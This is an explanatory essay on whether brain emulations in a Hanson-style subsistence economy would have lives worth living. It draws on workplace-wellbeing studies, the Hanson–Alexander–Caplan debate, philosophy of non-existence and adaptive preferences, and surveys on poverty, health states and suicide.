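Much of an employer's benefit from a pleasant workplace may come from people staying in it. In *The Value of Bonding at Work*, Belot and Hakimov (2026) gave randomly chosen offices of a large microfinance firm small subsidies for social activities over three months. Friendships at work increased, and staff turnover fell by more than four percentage points from a baseline of between 9% and 13%. Individual productivity didn't change, although the offices did better as teams in the last month. Lower turnover saves money for an employer of humans, but it would save nothing for the owner of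 an emulation, who already has a copy of every worker on file.

*Enhancing workplace well-being through reappraisal in a nationwide field experiment* (Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more hopeful experiment with 4,054 workers in American early education. Some learned to reinterpret difficult situations, and six months later they did better than a comparison group on some measures of both well-being and job performance. But the training may have improved their work by helping them deal with setbacks, whether or not it made them happier.

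The business case for happy employees isn't settled. *Switching off automatic pilot to promote wellbeing and performance in the workplace* reports that two reviews covering more than 40 studies and 34,000 participants were inconclusive, possibly because researchers measure both happiness and productivity in so many ways. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, one of the researchers on the BT study, disagrees. He told Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which he directs, that the moral and business cases "are now settled".

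Even if the question were settled for humans, it would still be open for emulations, because these experiments changed people's moods only a little and mostly for a short time. None tested a mind kept permanently delighted or anxious. The owner of an emulation could run that test in an afternoon by giving a hundred copies different moods and comparing their work.

The owner would also have to act on the results, because small differences in output matter a great deal when wages are near subsistence. Suppose, using Hanson's guess of a 10% margin, that an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run and earns $1,100. If a cheerful worker is 12% more productive than a gloomy one, an employer with gloomy workers would lose money at the going price. Competition would then force even a heartless owner to keep workers happy. If anxiety is more productive, a free emulation with the same margin, unlike an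 owned one, could choose to be happy and still cover its costs, as long as happiness reduced its output by no more than about 9%. With a margin of 1%, it could give up only 1%.

### Poverty without hunger or pain

Hanson thinks people picture poor emulations too grimly. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he wrote that they might have to work many hours to survive, but would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and that their appearance and surroundings would look very luxurious to us. According to Alexander's review, Hanson also expects low unemployment and hardly any petty crime. He expects the emulations who get no leisure to be mostly copies of people who like hard work and don't miss leisure.

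One reader objected that these benefits are limited, since removing hunger and pain helps only once and anyone can enjoy a view only so much. Another argued that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who didn't care about them at all and gave all their attention to the job. The next commenter accepted that the surroundings mustn't distract workers too much, but said they could still be luxurious.

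Distraction is a much stronger objection to giving emulations pleasures than to sparing them misery. Hunger and toothache distract people, so an employer has good reason to leave them out of the program, apart from any pain kept in reserve as a threat. The view from a virtual palace costs almost nothing to draw, but looking at it takes time. If a worker earning $1,100 a year spends 1% of working hours looking at the view, the employer loses $11, which could be more than the cost of drawing it. Emulations would have beautiful surroundings only if these paid for themselves, perhaps by keeping workers calm or rested, or if workers spent part of their surplus on them. Poor emulations could therefore be fairly safe from the physical miseries of poverty but have little to enjoy except the work.

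Enthusiasm for their work might be enough to make emulations happy. One reader quoted a saying, attributed to both Einstein and Kingsley, that all people need to be really happy is something to be enthusiastic about. But this depends on somebody wanting enthusiastic workers.

### Would competition leave anything human?

Alexander worries that competition would affect more than the scenery. In his *Book review* he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and its chief executive with software. Next, automated banks replace the shareholders, who had wanted yachts. Finally, no parents are buying cars to drive their children to football any more, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories. Every step makes money and the economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits. Alexander takes this idea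 of an "Ascended Economy" from his reading of the writer Nick Land. He sees an economy of emulations as an early stage of it, in which partly stripped-down people do the jobs of robots.

Alexander expects employers to strip away more of what distracts emulations from work. Hanson suggests in his book that emulations may choose to suppress their sexual desires, which take up time and attention. Alexander thinks this would happen almost immediately, since a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already do it. He expects stimulants to come next. Their main drawbacks today are addiction and damage to health, but an emulation has no body to damage, and its employer can reload it from a backup. If a worker's mind started to wander, the employer would increase the dose.

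The last tweak is direct control of the brain's reward system. Alexander says that someone whose boss controls their pleasure is far more abject than a slave. Combined with the stimulants, this would produce workers who never think about anything except the current task and never want to. He isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, since they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness.

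Such a worker might still feel wonderful. Alexander admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects because humans value things besides pleasure and security, and he wants to defend those values even if they are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson asks readers to study the lives of emulations from the inside, and to find out what emulations enjoy and take pride in, before rejecting such lives. The two men would still disagree about this even if they knew exactly how the workers felt.

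A pleasure switch doesn't guarantee much pleasure, though. An owner who used it as a reward would turn it on only when the worker finished a job. If workers were faster when craving pleasure than when content, they would spend most of their lives craving it.

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing value in people only when they are at leisure, having sex or daydreaming. He finds this odd coming from Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be much more productive on drugs that made him forget sex and concentrate on immediate tasks. He says there would be demand for many copies of Alexander, more or less as he is, in an economy of emulations.

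Hanson argues that the parts of the mind that look like distractions have uses. Breaks make people more productive even when they are already motivated. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex help to hold relationships together. Because these traits helped our ancestors compete, he expects repairing and reusing them to make more sense than discarding them.

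This is a good answer to the idea that employers would quickly turn everyone into a mindless drudge, at least in jobs that need judgement over months or years. It is much weaker for short jobs, because a copy that exists for an hour has no use for friends or skill at office politics, and Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies. A reader under his post pointed out that nobody needs to redesign the whole mind. If someone found a change that let an emulation do the same work with 10% less computing power, copies of the altered worker could take over an entire industry. The inventors could charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee, which would lead many researchers to look for such changes. Each change might remove only a little of what Hanson wants to keep, but there could be thousands of them. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances and is confident only that thoughtless workers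 wouldn't be the most productive in the early period his book describes.

He also argues that people today would find it hard to deny the value of emulations absorbed in their work, because most of the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics. But workaholics may not enjoy their work. In *Uncovering the main and interacting impact of workaholism on momentary hedonic tone*, Menghini, Spagnoli and Balducci (2023) asked 139 full-time office workers how they felt up to six times a day on three working days. Those with stronger workaholic tendencies felt worse, on average, while they were working. Their moods also changed less as the day went on or the workload increased, which Menghini and colleagues think may be a numbness caused by long-term strain. The link between workaholism and low mood was stronger in women. In the University of Bologna's *People struggling with work addiction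 feel unwell even when they are working*, Balducci compares workaholism to other addictions, in which early euphoria gives way to a lasting bad mood.

The study is small and doesn't show that compulsive work causes unhappiness. Menghini and colleagues also use "workaholism" more narrowly than Hanson does, to mean a compulsion to work far more than anyone reasonably expects. Hanson is thinking of people who love what they do. But an employer who chose workers by their output might not be able to tell compulsive workers from enthusiastic ones, or might not care. If both produced the same amount, the market wouldn't favour the enthusiasts.

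### Workers who feel nothing

Caplan says emulations would feel neither good nor bad, because they wouldn't be conscious. At Econlib, he therefore called the mass slavery he predicted "a great outcome". He wrote that humans would be fabulously rich and safe, and that the emulations would suffer no more than paper in a shredder.

Caplan's readers weren't convinced. Dan Hill asked which component of a human mind engineers would have to leave out to avoid consciousness. Caplan could reply that they needn't leave anything out, because running a program doesn't produce experience, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Jan Mikkelsen noted that Caplan's own scheme has owners use threats to discover how much emulations can do, which makes more sense if the emulations can suffer. But this doesn't prove that they can, because an accurate emulation would beg for mercy as the original would,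 whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, an owner could never confirm Caplan's view by watching the workers. Peter McCluskey argued that an emulated manager who thought emulations had no experiences that mattered would have no obvious reason to care about its own future, so he expected emulated managers to treat their emulated staff with ordinary human empathy.

If Caplan is right, the emulations have no welfare, and their working conditions matter only for their effects on others. Emulation would also fail to revive the dead. A program with a dead woman's memories could tell her grandchildren how glad she was to be back, but she would gain nothing from it. If he is wrong and owners believe him, they could torture billions of people while believing they were harming no one. Treating unconscious programs kindly would only reduce output somewhat. Most respondents in Caviola and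 Saad's survey thought it very likely that a brain simulation could, in principle, have experiences, so it would be reckless to rely on Caplan's view.

Bostrom accepts that the first emulations could be conscious but worries that competition would later change this. Pleasure and pain might disappear first. They motivate animals, but an explicit representation of goals, or another design without anything like feelings, might motivate a complex artificial mind better. Consciousness itself could disappear next, as owners modified emulations further from their human form or replaced them with AI that was never built like a brain. He thinks unconscious workers are most likely with AI, so an economy that goes straight to AI could end up with unconscious workers without ever using emulations.

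Bostrom thinks this loss of feeling could eliminate almost all the value in the future. Nobody would suffer, but the economy would fill up with workers who got nothing out of their lives, using resources that could have supported people who did. For the emulations themselves, the change would be bad if their lives had been joyful, but a relief if their lives had been like that of the runner on the treadmill.

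The change could also be hard to detect. If customers liked cheerful staff, owners would keep the smiles and friendly remarks through every modification, and a worker might keep saying it loved its job long after it had stopped feeling anything. A revived person living on a trust fund wouldn't have to compete for a job, so they could keep a slow, easily distracted human mind for as long as the money lasted.

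## What makes a life worse than non-existence by a person's own preferences?

A life is worse than non-existence by a person's own preferences if they would rather not have it, once informed and after reflection. This is different from being unhappy. Some people want to go on living through years of pain, while an emulation whose employer keeps it in a good mood might wish, on reflection, that nobody had started it. The definition has two difficulties. It seems to compare a life with nothing at all, and people's preferences about their lives can change, or other people can change them.

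### Comparing a life with nothing

When we say a patient is worse off than yesterday, we compare the patient's condition on two days. Someone who never exists has no condition to compare and, as the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007) points out, doesn't even have a welfare level of zero.

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that it can't be better for a woman to live than never to have lived. If it were, then never having lived would have been worse for her, but there would have been no woman for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, note that the same argument, if it worked, would also show that existing can't be worse for anyone than never existing, however terrible their life.

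In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) imagines Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Parfit thinks it would be worse if Sam existed, because Sam's life would be bad for him and his non-existence wouldn't be. This explanation doesn't compare two conditions of Sam. Parfit thinks suffering is bad in itself, much as a weightlifter is good because of the weight he can lift, whereas a sports team is good only if it beats other teams. He adds that we would plainly harm an existing Sam by filling his life with suffering, and that the suffering would be no less bad for him if we caused it by creating him.

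Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend comparing a life with non-existence. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. A state of affairs is abstract, so we can talk about it even if it never happens, but the person has to exist. If Sam exists, it can be true that never existing is better for him than his life. It doesn't follow that never existing would have been better for him if he hadn't existed, because then the person would be missing. Broome's argument depends on that inference. To judge which state is better for Sam, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest asking what his guardian angel would prefer for his sake. If his life is bad enough, the angel would prefer that he not exist, and wouldn't have to assign a welfare level to his absence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the philosopher Melinda Roberts's claim that a non-existent person has zero welfare, which they call nonsensical.

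Broome also makes a comparison, but between a world with the life and a world without it. In the sense he thinks ethics needs, a life is worth living if the world with it is better, even if living it isn't better for the person.

A life is easier to compare with non-existence in terms of preferences than in terms of welfare. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, separates two claims that he thinks the philosopher David Heyd confuses: someone who doesn't exist can't wish for anything, but someone who does exist can wish they never had. An emulation can therefore coherently prefer never to have existed, whichever philosopher is right about welfare.

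People don't always prefer what is best for them, though. An emulation might hate every day of its work and still want to live because its wages pay to keep its daughter running. Its life would then be bad for it but not worse than non-existence by its own preferences.

### Starting a life and going on with one

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes someone who is dying painfully, has said his farewells, and decides that lingering on would be worse than dying. To decide this, he only has to consider what lies ahead and whether he wants to go through it, without imagining what being dead is like. Parfit thinks that if people can judge part of a life this way, they can judge a whole life too.

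Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, argues that whole lives are harder to judge. If you like ketchup on your chips but it has run out, you might call vinegar better than nothing, meaning that chips with vinegar are better than plain chips. Similarly, the dying man can judge whether his last weeks improve the life he has already lived. But when someone judges a whole life, there is no earlier part to add it to.

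"Worth living" can mean worth continuing or worth starting. A life is worth continuing if it is better for it to go on than to end now, and this can change from year to year. A life is worth starting if it is better for it to happen than never to happen, and this depends on the life as a whole.

The philosopher David Benatar thinks that starting a life should meet a higher standard than continuing one. In a passage that Bayne quotes, he observes that most people don't think a missing limb makes a life worth ending, yet most of them think it better not to create somebody who will lack a limb. Benatar makes a more radical argument in *Every Conceivable Harm*. He argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, and that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing therefore has an advantage over a life with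 pain in it, while the life's pleasures give it no advantage over never existing. He concludes that any life containing some pain is not worth starting, even if it is wonderful and well worth continuing.

Benatar defends this by pointing to widely shared judgements. We feel sad for people who suffer far away, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited planet. We think it wrong to create a miserable child, but we don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy one. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposed a simpler explanation of the judgement about children, which is that people may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this only restates the judgement it is supposed to explain.

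Parfit makes a better objection in his 2017 paper, although he doesn't aim it at Benatar by name. If creating someone can be bad for them even though they would not otherwise have been better off, it can also be good for them even though they would not otherwise have been worse off. He allows that our reasons to avoid harm may be stronger than our reasons to give benefits, but only as a matter of degree. That would raise the standard for starting a life without making it impossible to meet.

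Bayne doubts that there are separate standards for whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. He thinks a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods outweigh its harms. He asks whether it would still seem wrong to create someone without a limb in a world where everybody lacked one. He also suspects that people confuse "this life isn't worth starting" with "the parents should have had a different child who would be better off". An employer could make the same mistake about a copy by condemning its life only because a happier copy was available.

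Engineers might be able to give emulations lives without any pain, and such a life could be one of the few that pass Benatar's test. But he uses pain as an example of harms in general, so an emulation's painless life could still fail the test if it lost everyone it loved.

### Why revival is different from birth

A revived person has already lived, so the alternative to revival is to stay dead. This removes much of the logical difficulty, because we can compare a life that ended at death with a longer one that includes the time as an emulation, without deciding how well off a dead person is. Parfit makes the same point when he says that being killed harms us because the rest of our life would have been good, even though being dead isn't a way of being badly off.

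Suppose a man has 70 years worth +1 each and is then revived as an emulation for 30 years worth −0.5 each. His whole life totals +55, so it was worth starting, but the emulated years total −15, so he would have been better off not being revived. Another man has 20 years worth −1 each and then 50 years as an emulation worth +1 each. His first life was worse than nothing, but revival brings the total to +30.

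These sums assume that the emulation is the person who died. If it is a new person who remembers the first 70 years but did not live them, its entire life is the 30 bad years, and that life should never have been started. The same question arises for every copy made from an emulation. A copy feels as if it is continuing a life, but if it is a new person, making the copy starts a new life.

Benatar's asymmetry argument against birth doesn't apply in the same way to revival. He holds that missing pleasure matters when it deprives somebody, and a person in storage is plausibly being deprived. Someone could therefore agree with him that nobody should have children and still want to be revived.

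### Where the zero point lies

Comparing a life with non-existence requires a zero point, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Where that point lies depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit sorts theories about this into three kinds. Hedonists judge a life by how happy it is, desire theorists by how well it fulfils the person's desires, and objective-list theorists by things they consider good or bad for people whether or not people want them.

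For a hedonist, the obvious zero is a life in which pleasure and pain cancel out. But someone has to decide how much pain cancels how much pleasure. Brown considers the view that pain counts double:

value = pleasure − 2 × pain

A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth +4 if the two count equally, but −4 if pain counts twice as much. The weight given to pain can therefore determine whether a life is better or worse than non-existence.

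Another way to set the zero point is to imagine an empty life, such as one spent entirely in a coma, without any feeling. Broome accepts that this life contains zero wellbeing, but he thinks it is an open question whether it would have been better if nobody had lived it. If it would have been better, a life could be slightly better than an empty one and still not be worth starting.

A desire theorist might say that a life has zero value when its satisfied and frustrated desires balance. Pallies warns in *Pessimism and Procreation* that many ordinary lives could fall below zero, since it would be surprising if people usually got what they wanted. An employer could also manipulate the count by giving a worker thousands of trivial desires, such as wanting to finish the next line of a form, and satisfying them all. It seems better to ask which whole life the worker would prefer. But Brown points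 out that such preferences may not break down into separate goods and bads. Someone might want another twenty years only if their family were there, so an extra year has no fixed value.

An objective list usually includes things like friendship, knowledge and achievement, and Pallies argues that it should include their opposites as well. A life is then at zero when its goods balance its bads, so locating zero requires giving each item a weight and deciding whether the absence of a good counts as a bad. Having no friends leaves a life no worse than zero if it is only the lack of a good, but loneliness can push a life below zero if it is a bad in its own right.

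### A contented worker with nobody left

Elena, a hypothetical bookkeeper, died at 68 and wakes as an emulation. She spends every waking hour checking company accounts. Engineers keep her mildly content at all times, and she feels no pain. Her husband and daughters died long ago and were not preserved, and her job leaves no time to make friends.

| Theory | Where zero lies | Elena's life |
|---|---|---|
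| Hedonism | Pleasure and pain cancel out | Clearly above zero, however heavily pain counts |
| Desire theory, adding up desires | Satisfied and frustrated desires balance | Probably above zero, because every finished account satisfies a desire |
| Desire theory, judging the whole life | She would be indifferent between having the life and not having it | Depends on how much she wants the work when she can't have her family |
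| Objective list | Goods and bads on the list balance | Above zero if being alone is only a missing good, possibly below it if loneliness is a harm |

The hedonist's answer depends on what pleasure is, though it looks the most secure. Parfit describes a version of hedonism in which an experience is better the more the person wants it while having it. His example is Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. By this standard, Elena's contentment might be a poor state for her if she would rather grieve for her husband than feel mildly pleased all day. It would be a good state for her if the engineers also made her want the contentment.

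The theories can also rate Elena's life differently than she does. A strict list theorist might put it at −10 even though she is thankful for every year of it, and a simple hedonist might put it at +30 even though she would have chosen to stay dead.

### Which of her preferences should count?

Elena doesn't have one preference about her life. Suppose people put the question to her at different times and in different forms.

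| When she answers | What the question is about | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before she died | Being revived without her family | She would rather stay dead |
| On a normal working afternoon | That afternoon | She is glad to have it |
| On her wedding anniversary | That day | She wishes she had skipped it |
| After a year, before learning that engineers control her mood | The years ahead | She wants to go on |
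| A month after learning about it, with the control off | The years ahead | She wants to go on, though less strongly |
| On the same evening | Her whole life since birth | She is glad she was born |

The revived life fails if we judge it by her answer before death or her answer on the anniversary. It passes by her other four answers, although her being glad she was born is weak evidence about the revived part of her life.

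Momentary preferences are a bad guide to whether a life should exist. People in a panic want things to stop, and people enjoying themselves don't think much about the decades ahead. A lasting preference is better evidence of what somebody wants, provided they have the relevant facts. For Elena, those facts include what happened to her family, who sets her mood, and what else she could do with her time. She said yes both before she learned about the mood control and afterwards, with the control off, but the second answer is stronger evidence of what she wants.

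It also matters whether the preference is about one day or a whole life. Someone with thirty years ahead can wish to skip a terrible Tuesday and still want the thirty years. If a copy exists only for that Tuesday and is a new person, its preference about the day is a preference about its entire life, but if the copy is really Elena, the day is one bad day in a long life.

The conflict between her answers before and after revival is harder to resolve. She had never lived as an emulation when she refused, so she may have been wrong about what it would be like. Parfit's example of a dying man suggests a way to correct for this. The man looks back and asks whether he would have wanted the later part of his life if he had known what it would contain. If Elena were given an accurate description of the accounts, the contentment and the empty evenings on her deathbed, she might still refuse, and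 find the contentment the most horrifying part. The later Elena knows the same facts and wants to continue. They disagree because her values have changed, so more information won't settle it.

The two answers can guide different decisions. Whoever decides whether to revive her should give great weight to her refusal, because it is the only settled view she has at that point. Once she is running, ending her life because of what she wanted before would override the person she is now. That decision should depend on a lasting, informed preference, formed after revival, about all the time she has left.

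Pallies gives a reason why Elena's later approval could matter even to the earlier decision. In his example, you wake your sick father to watch a meteor shower. He will feel worse for it and will sleep through a sunrise he would have enjoyed just as much, but you know he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks his future approval weakens your reason to let him sleep, perhaps enough to make waking him permissible. But the father never said he wanted to sleep, whereas Elena refused. If later approval were always enough, anyone who could edit minds could justify doing anything to a person by making them grateful afterwards.

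### Workers who have learned to love it

An adaptive preference is one that formed, or that somebody selected, to fit poor circumstances. For example, a prisoner may stop wanting to go outside. This may make prison easier to bear, but if he says he doesn't mind being there, that is only weak evidence that prison is good for him.

Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, argues that nearly everyone may be biased towards calling their own life good. People adapt to disasters faster than they expect, remember good events more readily than bad ones, and tend to think that whatever happened was for the best. For example, the original drummer of the Beatles is reportedly glad that the band dropped him before it became famous. People also judge their lives by comparing them with those of people around them, so an emulation whose colleagues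 all work without a break might think it was doing well. People with all these biases could still live in wonderful conditions, so Marsh doesn't conclude that most lives are bad, but worries that people would call their lives good either way.

Emulation could make this much worse, because falling wages would select minds that value life even when it is hard, and owners could edit the rest. Editing can make testimony even less reliable than selection does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer describes a job to 1,000 people, of whom 100 would want such a life after informed reflection. All 100 say yes, and so do 90 of the other 900, because they have adapted to hardship or haven't thought about it. Of the 190 who say yes, 53% are right about themselves. If an engineer instead makes all 1,000 say yes without changing what they would want on reflection, only 10% are right, and the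 employer learns nothing from their answers.

If the employer picks one of the 190 and makes a million copies, a million workers will report that they love their lives, but their reports are only one person's testimony. There is a 47% chance that the employer picked someone who was mistaken.

But sincerely wanting a hard life because of unusual tastes is different from wanting one by mistake. If a worker wants a hard life after learning the facts and thinking about it for years, that life isn't worse than non-existence by the worker's own preferences.

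Deep editing is the hardest case. An engineer might change what a worker wants on informed reflection, as well as what it says. The worker would then be telling the truth about its preferences, and a desire theorist who counts only present desires would have to call its life good. A hedonist would still ask how the life feels, and a list theorist could still object that the worker has no friends. We can at least ask whether Elena would have agreed to the edit before an engineer overwrote her values, but a mind designed from the start to love bookkeeping has no earlier self to consult.

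### Who may overrule her?

None of this shows that outsiders are better judges. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Marsh quotes, thinks we should generally defer to people about whether their own lives are worth living. They usually know more about their lives than anyone else does, and liking parts of a life can help make those parts good. Marsh partly agrees, but thinks people can still be unreliable judges of their own lives.

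Pallies goes further, arguing that it is at least a little paternalistic to treat someone's welfare as decisive when they approve of what happened to them. People care about more than their own welfare. Elena may care about doing honest work, or about being the last person who remembers her daughters, and a welfare score could miss both. An outsider who tells her that her life is worse than nothing can't justify that claim just by showing that something caused her to want it. Evolution and habit shaped the outsider's wish to live too, so a rule that dismissed preferences because of their origins would also dismiss the outsider's.

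The outsider therefore needs to identify something more specific that distorts her judgement, such as a lie she believes, a threat, or a mood control she can't turn off. Finding one would justify telling her the truth or turning off the control and then asking her again, but it wouldn't by itself justify deleting her. If she still wanted to go on living, anyone who ended her life for her own good would be imposing their theory of welfare on a person who had considered and rejected it.

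An owner who wants to make more workers like Elena needs better evidence than her present contentment, because the owner helped produce it. The owner could have described the life to Elena before changing anything about her, given her time to think, and let her refuse.

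## What do people in poverty, pain or forced labour say about their lives?

Very poor people mostly seem to think their lives are better than death, but most people who aren't poor say they would give up many years of life to stay out of poverty. The evidence from severe illness is harder to interpret, and there is very little systematic evidence from people in forced labour.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson tries to reassure readers about what emulations would earn by pointing out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan replied that this would only make things worse for a middle-class parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage. But the parent's dismay shows only that a richer life is better, which Hanson doesn't deny. Whether subsistence lives are worth having depends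 on how the people living them judge them. We have no surveys of medieval peasants, so the best substitute is to ask people who are alive now.

### How bad does life have to get?

In Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2008, people in poorer countries tended to be less satisfied with their standard of living, as Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) shows. But people can be dissatisfied and still very much want to live, so researchers have also asked where on a scale from 0 to 10 a life stops being worth having. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight results, including these:

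| What the researchers asked about | Who answered | Result (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
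| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for an extra year of life | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The people in Ghana and Kenya set the line lowest, judging almost any life above the very bottom of the scale to be better than dying. This supports Hanson's view, though 70 people is a tiny sample, and some of them may have adapted to having little.

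The British answers depend heavily on the wording. A life rated 3 out of 10 is well below the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, but well above the point where people say life isn't worth living. The 1,800 people drew the line at nearly the same point for dying and for non-existence, whereas Benatar thinks a life has to be much better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing. Their answers are only weak evidence against him, because the survey mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

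Some people's lives are probably below the neutral point, wherever it is. Vinding notes in *Narrative Self-Deception* that about 200 million people put their lives in the lowest category in the 2017 World Happiness Report, on a scale that didn't allow negative ratings. *Global life satisfaction distribution* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's tentative suggestion that about 10% of people have lives below the neutral point.

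### Would people rather be poor or die sooner?

Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked people to weigh poverty directly against death. Their Melbourne Institute working paper, *For Shorter or Poorer*, reports an online survey of nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug could give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but paying for it would put them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives.

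The researchers wanted to estimate θ, the share of a year's value that someone loses by being poor during it. If θ is 0, poverty costs nothing, and if θ is 1, a year in poverty is no better than being dead. Suppose a person has D years left without the drug and would gain N more with it. Ignoring any preference for having good things sooner, they should take the drug if

(1 − θ)(D + N) > D, which is the same as θ < N / (D + N)

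Someone who turns down 5 extra years when they have 10 left therefore has a θ of at least one third. The researchers varied D and N to estimate how θ is distributed in each country.

They suggest a benchmark θ of 0.75, from a plausible range of 0.5 to 1. At 0.75, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of a year out of poverty, and losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. A person with ten years left would then accept poverty only in return for more than 30 extra years of life.

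Before they were told how many years a drug would add to their lives, 53% of people said they were not at all interested in it if it would leave them poor, compared with 27% if it would halve their household income and 8% if it were free. Only 16% were definitely interested if it would leave them poor. In another question, 67% thought people in their country would rather live to 50 free from poverty than to 75 in poverty.

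These results don't show that people think a poor life is worse than none, though they seem to count against Hanson. Decerf and colleagues assumed for policy reasons that poverty can't be worse than death, so θ can't go above 1. Someone who thinks a life in poverty is barely worth living and someone who thinks it is horrible would both have a θ of 1 or close to it. Most respondents were also imagining a fall into poverty, with the losses that involves.

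People who were closer to poverty minded it less. Richer respondents were less willing to take the drug if it would make them poor. Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, had by far the lowest median θ, at 0.64, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 in the others. With ten years left, the median Nigerian would accept poverty in exchange for about 18 extra years of life. The median Briton, at 0.92, would want about 115, far more than any drug in the survey offered. But the Nigerian sample wasn't typical, since 73% had been to university, compared with 9% of the population. The poverty line also differed between countries, and was $16,800 per person per year in the US and about $950 in Nigeria.

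Hanson could also reply that poverty would hurt emulations less. In another passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson argues that emulations wouldn't feel the shame of low status that poor people feel in rich countries, because most other emulations would be poor too. And if he is right that the market needs only a few willing workers to copy, the 16% who were definitely interested would be more than enough, although a revived person is more likely to be one of the 53%.

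### Worse than dead

Health economists ask similar questions about illness. In Britain they mostly use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible health states. These states are valued on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

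Interviewers value the states in between with a method called the time trade-off. Suppose an interviewer describes a life with severe pain, in which the person can't wash or dress without help. The respondent compares ten years of this life with a shorter time in full health. If six healthy years seem as good as the ten years in pain, the state is worth 6/10, or 0.6.

Some respondents would rather die at once than live through the ten bad years. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the bad ones and asks how many healthy years, followed by death, would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the value is (7 − 10)/10, or −0.3, because the respondent would give up three healthy years to avoid ten years in that state. The lowest possible value is −1, since nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years.

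In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) used this method with a representative sample of British adults. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, each of the 1,200 participants valued ten states, and the worst possible state had a value of −0.567. A typical respondent would therefore give up more than half of ten healthy years to avoid ten years with extreme problems of every kind.

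The share of health states rated worse than dead varies a lot between studies. It was 5.1% in an earlier set of values for England, according to *Valuing health-related quality of life*, but over a third in the set from the 1990s, which used a three-level version of the questionnaire. The low English figure is disputed. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) report in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that an official review found problems with some of the interviews behind it.

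Few people are in such states. Cheng and colleagues applied the new British values to 7,169 adults from a 2017 national health survey, and 1.2% scored below zero. People who called their own health "very bad" averaged 0.243. The survey did not cover care homes and other institutions, so the true share below zero is probably higher.

A score below zero means that members of the public, most of whom had to imagine the state, would rather be dead than spend ten years in it. It doesn't mean that the person in that state would rather be dead. Patients often value their own condition more highly than the public does, though not in every study. Patients may know better, because healthy people think about what they would lose and underestimate how well they would adapt. But the sickest patients are the least able to take part in interviews.

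### Suicide as evidence

In a 2011 Econlib post, Caplan argued that people's behaviour confirms they are glad to be alive. He wrote that life is a good with virtually "free disposal", yet suicide is extremely rare. He concluded that almost everyone would have agreed to be born if anyone could have asked them.

The writer Sarah Perry replied in the comments under her pen name, Sister Y. She asked why, if ending one's life were so easy, suicide is more common among doctors, vets and police officers than among people whose jobs are as stressful but who have less access to the means. According to a review titled *Every Cradle is a Grave*, she also argues in her book of the same name that suicide is frightening, difficult and risky. People fear surviving with terrible injuries, hurting those they love or being damned, and if they tell anyone what they are thinking, they may be locked in a psychiatric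 ward.

Perry's objection is easy to put into symbols. Let V be how much better it seems to a person to live out their remaining life than to die now, and let K be everything that makes dying hard, from fear to the grief of their family. Someone who acts on these alone will stay alive if

V + K > 0

If K is 20, a person whose future is worth −5 to them will go on living. An observer can infer from their survival only that V is above −20.

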